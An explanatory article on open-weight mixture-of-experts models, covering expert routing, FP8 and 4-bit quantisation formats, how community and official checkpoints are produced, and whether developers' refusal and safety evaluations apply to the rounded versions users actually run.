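# Open-weight releases of large mixture-of-experts models: FP8 checkpoints, quantisation and safety behaviour

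## Open weights, expert models and number formats

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download and run. Some of the largest come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, and Meta released another, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026. All of these are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights but use only a small share of them for any one word. Storing the weights takes a lot of memory, so developers and users increasingly round them from the once-usual 16-bit formats to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and may change what the model can do and which requests it declines.

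### Weights, checkpoints and openness

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Most of this computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed and determine the model's behaviour.

A checkpoint is a stored set of a model's weights in a particular number format, so one model can have several checkpoints. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a guide to running a smaller Meta model with the serving program vLLM, lists a 59.58 GB 16-bit checkpoint from Meta and a 32.78 GB 8-bit checkpoint from the software company Red Hat. Meta's checkpoint is official because Meta developed the model, while Red Hat's is a community checkpoint, a label that covers large companies as well as hobbyists.

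"Open-weight" describes only the availability of the weights. When Meta kept its first Muse Spark model largely in-house in April 2026, Fortune (2026) contrasted it with the company's earlier open-weight models, which anyone could download for free, run on their own equipment, modify and fine-tune (train further on new examples). Open source requires more than weights. TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race* pointed out that Meta released the weights of its 2025 Llama 4 models without source code or training data. Without those, an outsider can alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. According to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), that definition requires the freedom to use, study,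 modify and share a system, and weights alone do not satisfy it. The same article warns that no single definition of an "open" model is generally accepted. Licences also vary. Muse Spark Open is an open-weight model, but Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement with Meta before they sell access to it.

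Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly replace it, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A developer that has published the weights can delete its download page and end the licence, but neither step removes the copies other people have downloaded. Those copies work without any connection to the developer, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. The developer may publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it. A flaw found after release, including one in the model's safety behaviour, therefore stays in circulation for as long as somebody keeps the file.

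### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. In a conventional, or dense, model, every token uses all the weights of the feed-forward network.

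An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a small component, the router, that picks a few of them for each token. Write *x* for the token's vector and *N* for the number of experts. In a common version the layer works as follows:

1. The router computes a score for every expert, *sᵢ* = *rᵢ* · *x*, where *rᵢ* is a list of weights that the router learned for expert *i*.
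2. It keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores. Call this set *S*.
3. It turns the scores in *S* into gating weights that add up to one: *gᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*), with the sum running over the experts *j* in *S*.
4. Only the experts in *S* run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum *y* = Σ *gᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*x*), where *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*.

If four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and *k* is 2, the first two run, with gating weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two do not process this token at this layer, though they may well process the next one. Designs differ in details such as the formula that turns scores into gating weights. Many also include a shared expert that processes every token regardless of the router's scores. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* lists DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 and Kimi K2 as models that have one, while Alibaba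 dropped it from Qwen3 without giving a reason.

*Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) explains that the experts in an MoE model specialise through training, not because anyone assigns them subjects. The word "expert" is therefore somewhat misleading, as is TechTarget's description of the parts of an MoE model as trained in specific subjects. The paper adds that the design lets a model's capacity grow without a proportional rise in the computation per token.

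Developers quote both the total number of weights and the number of active parameters, which are the weights used to process one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion in total and 42 billion active, or about 5%. Other recent models activate a smaller share of their weights. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights, 13 billion of them active. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights, 95 billion of them active, and selects 10 of 512 experts at each MoE layer, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026).

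We can also use these figures to estimate how many of the weights are in the experts. Let *E* be the number of weights in the routed experts and *D* the number in everything else (attention, the router, shared experts, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back). The total is *D* + *E*, and the active count is roughly *D* + (*k*/*N*)*E*. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion weights, about 10 billion of them active, and picks 8 of 256 experts per layer, according to the Nvidia forum post *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark*. Solving the two equations puts about 116 billion weights, 95% of the model, in the experts. For Muse Spark Open, it is enough to subtract the active count from the total, which gives 774 billion weights unused for any given token. Practically all of those must belong to experts, since the rest of the network runs every time.

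### Why every expert takes up memory

In practice, operators load all of a model's weights into memory even if it uses only 5% of them per token, because the 5% changes constantly. The router selects experts afresh for every token at every MoE layer, and its selection at one layer depends on the output of the layer before, so the serving program cannot determine in advance which experts it will need. Generating a long answer or serving many users soon requires most of them. A program can leave experts on disk and load them on demand, but disks are far slower than working memory, so this slows the model down. ByteByteGo notes that Kimi K2, with its trillion weights, requires a cluster of graphics processors no matter how few experts run per token.

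Sparsity does reduce the reading and arithmetic needed for each token. Meta's announcement describes Muse Spark Open running on two Apple Mac Studio computers, each with up to 512 GB of memory that can be read at 1.2 terabytes per second. At 4.25 bits per weight, the 42 billion active weights take up about 22 GB, which takes 19 milliseconds to read at that speed. Reading all 816 billion weights would take about 360 milliseconds, so a dense model of the same size would produce fewer than three tokens per second from such memory. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports more than 36 tokens per second for Muse Spark Open on four linked machines.

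An MoE model needs the storage of a very large model but only the computation of a much smaller one. Storage is the first constraint, and the direct way to reduce it without removing experts is to store each weight in fewer bits.

### Quantisation and the memory sum

Quantisation means storing numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits, which rounds them. A block of neighbouring weights usually shares a scale, a stored number that the program multiplies by the rounded values to recover approximate weights. Suppose a block contains 0.37, −0.82 and 0.05, and the scale is 0.12. Dividing the weights by the scale and rounding to whole numbers gives 3, −7 and 0. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.36, −0.84 and 0. The rounding errors are the differences from the original weights, here −0.01, −0.02 and −0.05.

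The main number formats for large MoE models use floating point, in which each number carries an exponent, as in scientific notation, so neighbouring values are closer together near zero. BF16, with 16 bits, is the usual full-precision reference. FP8 has 8 bits and comes in two variants, E4M3 with finer steps and E5M2 with a wider range. MXFP4 uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scale for each block of 32, an average of 4.25 bits per weight. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses an 8-bit scale for each block of 16, which raises the average to 4.5 bits. Developers can round the weights after training or use quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it.

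The memory for the weights is their number times the bits per weight, divided by eight to give bytes. For Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights:

| Format | Bits per weight | All 816 billion weights | The 42 billion active weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 1,632 GB | 84 GB |
| FP8 (scales left out) | 8 | 816 GB | 42 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 459 GB | 24 GB |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 434 GB | 22 GB |

Two Mac Studios with a combined 1,024 GB of memory cannot hold the 16-bit version of Muse Spark Open. On paper, they can hold an 8-bit version, or a 4-bit version with ample room to spare. Real checkpoints are larger than the parameter count multiplied by the nominal bits per weight. Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, says the 4-bit version requires 493 GB, or about 4.8 bits per weight. He gives no breakdown, but checkpoint makers often keep sensitive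 parts of a model in higher precision. The dense Muse Glimmer shows how much this can add to the size. vLLM's guide lists an FP8 checkpoint at 55% of the BF16 size, with some parts still in BF16, and an NVFP4 checkpoint of 25.42 GB, or 43%, where rounding every weight to NVFP4 would give 28%.

MoE models can come closer to the ideal saving because nearly all their weights are in the experts, and a developer can round only those. *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark* describes reducing that model from about 234 GB to 75.6 GB, 32% of the original, so that it fits in a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. DeepSeek built this approach into DeepSeek-V4, whose expert weights are in a 4-bit format, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). The need for this saving grows with model size. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles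 Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), and at 16 bits each the weights alone would take up 5,600 GB.

Besides the weights, a server must hold the attention cache, or KV cache, in memory. The cache stores intermediate results (keys and values) for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them, and it grows with the length of the conversation. A server can quantise the cache separately from the weights, so two people using the same checkpoint may be running different computations. *MiMo-V2.5-NVFP4 on 2x Spark Cluster*, another post on Nvidia's forum, describes a set-up with NVFP4 weights and a cache in the E4M3 variant of FP8.

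### Refusals, and the question of format

Safety tuning is training after the main training run that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the weights, so every downloaded copy includes it, but not the filters that a company runs on its own servers around a hosted model. Muse Spark Open therefore received additional safety training. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by a team at Meta, the aim was to make it more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails".

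Evaluators usually measure the result by the refusal rate, the share of a set of requests that the model declines. A high rate on harmful requests is good, but a model that declined everything would score 100%. Evaluators therefore also check for over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests, such as how to kill a stalled computer process.

Neither rate measures whether two versions of a model agree on individual prompts. If a quantised model answers five harmful requests that the original declined, and declines five that the original answered, the refusal rate is unchanged. Each of these ten prompts is a decision flip, a prompt on which the quantised model's answer or label differs from the original's.

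Meta reports that it evaluated Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model met its thresholds for release. Meta's announcement doesn't include the number format used in those tests. Someone with two Mac Studios will probably run the 4-bit version, in which the weights have been rounded, often by someone other than the developer. For Qwen3.8, a 4-bit checkpoint that LMSYS announced on launch day came from the people who built the serving software, not from Alibaba. Most measurements of refusal under quantisation come from small dense models rather than large mixture-of-experts models like these. Does an evaluation done in one format still hold when people run the model in another?

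## How an FP8 checkpoint is made

An FP8 checkpoint usually starts as a finished BF16 model, and the conversion is quick. *Motif-3 FP8*, a page by the user 0ppxnhximxr on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an unofficial conversion of Motif 3, an MoE model with 314 billion weights. The conversion took about seven minutes on a single graphics processor in August 2026 and replaced 308 billion of the weights with nearby 8-bit values. The rounding error depends on which numbers the 8-bit format can represent and on the scale used to fit the weights to those numbers.

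### The two 8-bit layouts

An FP8 number has one sign bit. The other seven bits hold an exponent, which selects a power of two, and a mantissa, which selects one of several evenly spaced values between that power and the next. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, defined the two layouts, E4M3 and E5M2. In E4M3, an exponent field *e* and a mantissa field *m* represent 2^(*e*−7) × (1 + *m*/8). In E5M2, they represent 2^(*e*−15) × (1 + *m*/4). When *e* is zero, a separate rule fills the gap down to zero with evenly spaced values.

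| | E4M3 | E5M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits, mantissa bits | 4, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Largest value | 448 | 57,344 |
| Smallest positive value | 0.00195 | 0.000015 |
| Values from 16 up to 32 | 16, 18, 20, … 30, 32 | 16, 20, 24, 28, 32 |
| Largest rounding error, outside the lowest range | about 6% | about 11% |

The gaps between representable numbers double with each power of two, so the rounding error grows with the number but stays roughly constant as a percentage of it. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and E5M2 for gradients, the corrections computed during training. A checkpoint holds weights, so E4M3 is the relevant layout.

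The usual conventions reserve the highest exponent for infinity and for "not a number", the code for an invalid result, which would limit E4M3 to a maximum of 240. The proposal drops infinity and keeps a single mantissa pattern for invalid results, which frees seven more values, from 256 to 448. Without infinity, there is no obvious code for a number above the range. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test cases, records that 1,000 becomes 448 under one convention and "not a number" under another. The standard allows both. A converter avoids the problem by scaling the weights to fit the range before it rounds them.

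### Scaling a block and rounding one weight

Most weights are small fractions, and the bottom of E4M3's range is coarse. Below about 0.016 the values stop getting closer together and stay 0.00195 apart. A weight of 0.0032, rounded directly, would become 0.0039, an error of 22%. Dividing by a small scale first moves the weights up to where the gaps are small relative to the numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way of doing this in blocks, and the Motif conversion uses the same block size:

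1. Split each weight matrix into blocks of 128 rows by 128 columns, or 16,384 weights.
2. Find the largest absolute weight in the block, *a*.
3. Set the scale *s* = *a* / 448, so that the largest weight lands on the largest E4M3 value.
4. Divide every weight in the block by *s* and round the result to the nearest E4M3 value, *q*.
5. Store the 8-bit codes for the *q* values, together with *s*.

When the model runs, the serving program multiplies *q* by *s*. (The Motif files label *s* an "inverse scale", because some software defines the scale the other way round, as 448/*a*.)

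If the largest weight in a block is 0.896, dividing it by 448, the largest E4M3 value, gives a scale of 0.002. A weight of 0.0371 divided by this scale is 18.55, which lies between the E4M3 values 18 and 20 and rounds to 18. The file stores 18 as a sign bit of 0, an exponent field of 11 and a mantissa field of 1, which represent 2⁴ × 1.125. Multiplying 18 by the scale returns 0.036, an error of 0.0011, or 3%. A weight of 0.0032 becomes 1.6, rounds to 1.625 and returns as 0.00325. Its error is under 2%, compared with 22% if it were rounded to E4M3 without scaling.

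A converter could instead use one scale for a whole matrix, or one for each row. But when many numbers share a scale, one unusually large number, an outlier, sets it for all of them. This does little harm to weights in E4M3, because a weight keeps its full relative precision until it is about 29,000 times smaller than the largest in its block, and rounds to zero only when it is about 459,000 times smaller. DeepSeek's developers chose small groups mainly because of outliers in the activations, the intermediate vectors that pass through the network.

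### Why 4-bit formats use smaller blocks

Four bits give only 16 codes. If the same block is mapped to whole numbers from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.896 / 7 = 0.128. Dividing the weight of 0.0371 by this scale gives 0.29, which rounds to zero. Every other weight in the block smaller in magnitude than 0.064, one fourteenth of the largest, also rounds to zero.

A 4-bit floating-point grid hardly helps. The usual format, E2M1, has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, and its positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) points out that the largest is only 12 times the smallest. In E4M3 the same ratio is about 229,000. When the block is scaled so that its largest weight is 6, our weight becomes 0.248, which again rounds to zero because it is just below 0.25, the midpoint between 0 and 0.5.

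With smaller blocks, an outlier affects fewer weights, since it reduces precision only for those that share its scale. The weight of 0.896 affects 16,383 others in a 128 by 128 block, but only 15 in a block of 16. If our weight of 0.0371 is in a small block with nothing above 0.07, the whole-number grid has a scale of 0.01. The weight then becomes 3.71, rounds to 4 and returns as 0.04, an error of 8%. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) cite earlier findings that one scale per matrix is insufficient below 8 bits, and evaluate a family of formats with one scale for every 32 values.

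Every scale takes up space, though. *MXCode* (2026) gives the average number of bits stored per weight as *b* + *c*/*B*, where *b* is the number of bits per value, *c* the number of bits per scale and *B* the block size. A 32-bit scale adds only about 0.002 bits per weight in a block of 16,384 weights. In a block of 16 it would add two bits per weight, raising a 4-bit format's average to 6 bits, so the small-block formats store their scales in 8 bits.

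| Format | Bits per value | Weights per scale | Bits per scale | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 128 by 128 blocks | 8 | 16,384 | 32 | 8.002 |
| MXFP8 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 8.25 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 4.25 |

### What stays in 16 bits

According to DeepSeek's report, the developers kept these parts of the model in BF16 or in 32 bits: the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output head (which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token), the router, the normalisation steps that rescale vectors between layers, and the attention operators. The report's reasons are that some operations are sensitive to low precision, and others need so little computation that keeping them precise adds almost no overhead.

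Both reasons apply to the router. A small error in its scores matters when two of them are close. If a model picks eight experts and the eighth and ninth score 1.00 and 0.99, a 2% error in one score can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. The router is also small. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-fp8*, another community conversion, mbehr90 lists 48 MoE layers of 512 experts each for this Alibaba model, and the stored expert matrices show that its vectors have 2,560 numbers. That makes about 63 million router weights, so storing them in FP8 instead of 16 bits would save about 63 MB from a 360 GB model. However, keeping the router in 16 bits doesn't guarantee unchanged routing, because its input vectors have already passed through rounded experts in earlier layers.

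The output head is vulnerable for a different reason, as no later layer can compensate for its errors. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) found a similar problem near the end of the network. A 12-billion-weight model failed to converge when every linear layer (a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix) was trained in 4 bits, and the last few linear layers were responsible. Nvidia recommends keeping up to about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision.

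Some conversions leave weights in BF16 only because of software limitations. The page *MiniMax-M3-FP8 (per-tensor static, experts-quantized)* describes a conversion that stores the experts, which make up 97% of the weights, in FP8. It keeps the attention weights in BF16 because vLLM cannot load the scales that this method would produce for them.

For Motif 3, 0ppxnhximxr rounded only the routed experts, which fill two large tables in each of 51 MoE layers. Attention, routers, shared experts, embeddings and the output head are bit-for-bit identical to the original. The checkpoint shrank by 49%, from 629.7 GB to 321.7 GB, because 308 billion weights went from two bytes to one. The scales added less than 0.1 GB.

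Qwen3.8-Flash-Next shrank much less in mbehr90's conversion, from 360 GB to 237 GB, or 34%. According to SemiAnalysis, the model includes a 51-billion-weight lookup table for short sequences of tokens. mbehr90 left this table in BF16. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8*, the page for another conversion, notes that Alibaba's official FP8 checkpoint stores the table in E4M3 as well. So two checkpoints of the same model can both be labelled FP8 but contain different weights.

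0ppxnhximxr also measured the rounding errors in all 308 billion converted weights. Their typical size (root mean square) was 2.65% of the typical weight, close to the 3% in the worked example and almost identical in all 102 tables. The largest error was 0.068. An E4M3 rounding error cannot exceed 1/28 of the largest weight in the block, so at least one block must contain a weight of 1.9 or more. These figures do not measure the model's answers, and 0ppxnhximxr had not completed a benchmark comparison with the original.

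### Rounding the activations too

The Motif checkpoint uses weight-only quantisation, or W8A16 (8-bit weights, 16-bit activations). The serving program converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the checkpoint saves memory and reading time but does not speed up the arithmetic. In a W8A8 set-up, the program also rounds the activations to 8 bits, and the processor multiplies the 8-bit numbers. According to DeepSeek's report, this is theoretically twice as fast as BF16.

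The processor needs more than 8 bits for the running total when it adds up thousands of these products. DeepSeek's developers found that the Nvidia H800 kept only about 14 bits. In a test that multiplied random matrices with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. They therefore moved the partial sums into 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. Two machines that handle the running total differently can compute slightly different results from the same FP8 file.

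Activations are also harder to scale than weights. The weights are fixed, so the converter can look up the largest one in each block, but the activations depend on the prompt. One solution is to compute the activation scales while the model runs. mbehr90 did this, with a new scale for each token's activations and one scale for each output channel of the weights. This method is uncalibrated, meaning that the conversion requires no sample text. The conversion also doesn't require running the model, which was essential because the standard conversion software could not load it. mbehr90 instead converted the files one at a time.

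A calibrated method first runs sample text through the model and uses the resulting activations to set the scales. The MiniMax-M3 conversion fixed its activation scales in advance from 512 samples. This avoids calculating them each time the model runs, but if a prompt produces larger activations than any sample did, they will exceed the range and the program must clip them. The samples came from a private dataset, so outsiders cannot check which kinds of text the scales suit.

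The MiniMax page also warns of a bug unrelated to rounding. Existing releases of vLLM dropped two constants from the model's formula when loading this kind of checkpoint. The model loaded without an error message but produced incoherent text. Anyone comparing an FP8 checkpoint with its original has to rule out such bugs before attributing differences to the number format.

### Rounding after training and during it

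The conversions of Motif 3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and MiniMax-M3 are all post-training quantisation, so the models had no chance to adapt to the errors.

DeepSeek-V3 instead used native FP8 training. Its developers ran most of the large multiplications in FP8 and kept a master copy of the weights in higher precision to accumulate the updates. The master copy is necessary because a single training step changes a weight very little. If a scaled weight is 18 and the next E4M3 value is 20, an update of 0.1 would be lost to rounding every time, but in the master copy ten such updates add up to 1. The program repeatedly rounds the master copy to FP8 during training, so the model learns with rounded weights. An FP8 checkpoint that keeps the same blocks and scales therefore adds no rounding beyond what the model was trained with. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper, states that no large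 open-source model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3.

Quantisation-aware training lies between the two. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues trained finished 32-bit models for a few more passes over the data, rounding the numbers whenever the model computed an answer but calculating the corrections in full precision. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the slope that training relies on is zero. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPTQ* that training-time methods get round this with an approximate slope. The weights can then move to values where rounding does less harm.

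The drawback of this extra training is its cost. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues skipped it for their two largest language models, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, because of the models' size. *ProQuant* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) still gives the cost of retraining as a reason to round MoE models after training. Community converters, unlike the developer, seldom have the original training data or the hardware to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

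### The main 4-bit formats and methods

MXFP4, NVFP4 and INT4 are number formats. AWQ and GPTQ are methods for choosing which rounded values to store, and GGUF is a file format that covers many bit widths.

MXFP4 stores weights as E2M1 values and uses 4.25 bits per weight. According to *CertiSum* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X processors can multiply these values directly. Each block's scale must be a power of two, so it seldom fits the block exactly. For our block with a maximum of 0.896, the ideal scale would be 0.149, and the nearest available scales are 0.125 and 0.25. With 0.125, the largest weight becomes 7.17, which exceeds E2M1's maximum of 6, so it is clipped to 6 and decoded as 0.75. With 0.25, it becomes 3.58, rounds to 4 and is decoded as 1.0. Both results are off by more than 10%. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) notes that the same restriction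 does little harm at 8 bits, where the range is much wider.

NVFP4, at 4.5 bits per weight, uses the same E2M1 values, but its block scales are in E4M3, which can represent values between the powers of two. An additional 32-bit scale for the whole matrix compensates for E4M3's narrower range. The largest weight in each block is therefore stored almost as precisely as in FP8. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the page of a community NVFP4 conversion of that model, describes testing two scales for every block, one that places the largest weight at 6 and another that places it at 4. The second avoids the wide gap between 4 and 6, and it was better for 45% of the blocks. Choosing the better scale for each block reduced the total squared error by 16%.

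INT4 uses 16 evenly spaced whole numbers. Many versions add a zero point, a stored offset that shifts the grid to fit a range that isn't centred on zero. If the weights in a group run from −0.02 to 0.13, a grid centred on zero needs steps of 0.019, while a shifted grid of 16 values needs steps of 0.01. Groups of 128 weights are common. With a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point per group, storage averages 4.16 bits per weight.

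AWQ, or activation-aware weight quantisation, normally produces INT4 weights in groups of 128, so it also comes to about 4.2 bits per weight. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that about 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest, and that they can be identified by the size of the activations they multiply. The method enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks the matching activations by the same factor. On the whole-number grid above, our weight of 0.0371 rounded to zero. Multiplied by four, it becomes 0.148 and rounds to 0.128, which is equivalent to 0.032 after division by four. Too large a factor reduces accuracy, because it can raise the scale for the whole group. In a 3-bit test on OPT-6.7B, a small dense model, doubling the important weights worked better than quadrupling them.

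GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time, to 3 or 4 bits per weight plus scales. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to offset the error. Suppose two inputs to a layer nearly always have the same value. If rounding lowers the first one's weight by 0.03, raising the second one's by 0.03 leaves the output almost unchanged. GPTQ uses sample text to determine which inputs move together, so it is also a calibrated method. Frantar and colleagues converted dense models of about 175 billion weights in roughly four hours on one processor. In an MoE model, each expert receives only the sample tokens that the router sends to it, so a rarely chosen expert may get very few.

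GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The number in a GGUF quantisation label is lower than the average number of bits used per weight. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* describes the type Q4_K, which groups eight blocks of 32 weights and gives each block a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. The popular preset Q4_K_M mixes several types and averages 4.84 bits on the dense model Llama 2 7B, according to llama.cpp's *quantize*. On the same model, Q2_K averages 3.35 bits and Q6_K averages 6.56. Calibration is optional, but documentation from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, suggests computing an "importance matrix" from sample text if the errors are larger than expected.

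Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize* warns that rounding an already rounded model can severely reduce quality compared with starting from 16 or 32 bits. The NVFP4 conversion of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next started from Alibaba's BF16 weights, but *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8* started from the official FP8 checkpoint, so it carries the errors of both roundings.

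## How developers publish large models in reduced precision

A checkpoint's model card, the page that accompanies its files on Hugging Face, normally gives the number format, the licence and a table of test scores. The scores don't always come from the file on that page, because some developers test a 16-bit model and publish an 8-bit copy next to it. Others train the model to work in 8 or 4 bits and publish only that version, so outsiders have no 16-bit original to compare it with.

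### Qwen: a 16-bit original with an official FP8 copy

Alibaba's Qwen team usually publishes a model in BF16 and adds an FP8 checkpoint made from it. One of these models, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, has 80 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. The weights take up about 160 GB in BF16 and half that in FP8. The FP8 version uses a block size of 128, like DeepSeek-V3.

The FP8 checkpoint has its own card, with scores on 24 benchmarks and a separate test of long inputs. Qwen states there that these results come "from the original bfloat16 model prior to FP8 quantization" (bfloat16 is the full name of BF16). The card therefore contains no scores for the FP8 checkpoint itself, which had about 267,000 downloads in one month. Qwen makes the same statement on its FP8 card for the reasoning version of the model and on its card for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model.

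The true FP8 scores may be very close to the BF16 ones, but readers cannot check this from the model card. On the long-input test, for example, BF16 accuracy falls from 98.5% with 4,000 tokens of text to 80.3% with a million, and the card does not show whether FP8 accuracy falls more steeply.

The model card has no refusal results for either format. It groups four of the benchmarks under "Alignment", a word that in AI safety usually refers to whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These four are a test of following instructions, a comparison of answers judged by another language model, and two writing tests, and none of them measures whether the model declines harmful requests.

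Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a newer model, follows the same release pattern. Its model card gives a size of 125 billion weights, 6 billion of them active, but SemiAnalysis explains that this excludes the 51-billion-weight lookup table and a 4-billion-weight module that predicts several tokens ahead. Including both brings the total to 180 billion, which matches the 360 GB BF16 release at two bytes per weight. A community guide, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 on 2× NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10) with SGLang*, lists the FP8 checkpoint at 172.8 GiB (about 186 GB). This is slightly more than one byte per weight, so Qwen must have rounded nearly all the weights.

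For this model, Qwen does make a claim about the FP8 copy itself. SemiAnalysis quotes the model card as saying that the FP8 copy's "performance metrics are nearly identical to those of the original model". This is more useful than BF16 scores alone because it implies that Qwen tested both versions. But "nearly identical" could mean a difference of 0.1 points or a full point, and the metrics may not include refusals. Two versions can also have similar average scores but make different decisions on individual prompts.

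Nvidia has published more detailed figures for its own 4-bit community checkpoint of the same model. The card for this NVFP4 version, released on 31 August 2026, lists FP8 and NVFP4 scores side by side on nine benchmarks (NVIDIA, 2026). The FP8 version scores 92.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 83.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line. The comparison includes no refusal test, and it cannot detect any loss between BF16 and FP8 because the FP8 baseline is itself a rounded model.

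Publishing both formats helps research because anyone with enough hardware can run the BF16 and FP8 checkpoints on the same harmful requests and count the differences, even if Qwen has not. Nobody outside DeepSeek can make this comparison for DeepSeek-V3, because the company did not publish both formats.

### DeepSeek: training and publishing in FP8

In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active. The developers had trained it in FP8, so they published only FP8 weights, with a script that converts them to BF16 for software that requires it.

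Converting an FP8 checkpoint to BF16 makes the file larger but does not recover any precision. In the earlier example, FP8 turned a weight of 0.0371 into 0.036, and it is still 0.036 in the 16-bit file. The original value exists only in the higher-precision master copy that DeepSeek kept during training and did not publish. A checkpoint labelled BF16 may therefore be a 16-bit original, as with Qwen, or one converted from FP8.

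The model learned with rounded weights, so the FP8 version is in that sense the model DeepSeek trained, and it is debatable whether the master copy would be a better reference. There is therefore no separate 16-bit model whose test results might not apply to the version people use.

DeepSeek's technical report offers some evidence on how FP8 training itself affects a model. The developers trained two smaller MoE models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion weights, each once in BF16 and once with their FP8 method. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, differed by less than 0.25% between the two versions. The comparison covers text prediction before safety tuning, so it provides little evidence about refusals. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of the full 671-billion-weight model for comparison.

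DeepSeek has since gone below 8 bits, storing the expert weights of DeepSeek-V4 in 4 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists the larger version, V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active. All 1.6 trillion weights would take up 3,200 GB at 16 bits, 1,600 GB at 8 bits, and 800 to 900 GB at 4 to 4.5 bits. The actual file must be somewhat larger than the 4-bit estimate if the weights outside the experts are stored in more bits.

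### gpt-oss and Kimi: post-training for 4 bits

OpenAI took a similar step with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but introduced the low-precision format later in training. According to OpenAI's model card, the company post-trained the models with the expert weights rounded to MXFP4. Post-training is the stage after the main training run, in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason through problems and decline harmful requests. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights, 5.1 billion of them active. The experts hold more than 90% of the weights, so rounding them reduces the checkpoint to about 65 GB, or 4.5 bits per weight on average, and the model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

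OpenAI published no 16-bit version, and it states on the Hugging Face page that it ran all its evaluations with the same MXFP4 quantisation. Its safety results, which include refusals of disallowed requests and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety tuning), therefore apply to the format that people download. The model also had a chance to adapt to the rounding during the stage of training in which it learned to refuse.

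The published safety results for gpt-oss apply directly to the MXFP4 model that users download. But outsiders cannot measure how much the rounding changed the model's behaviour, because there is no official unrounded version to test. If gpt-oss answers a harmful request, they cannot tell whether a 16-bit version would have declined it. The published results also don't cover files that users convert to another format.

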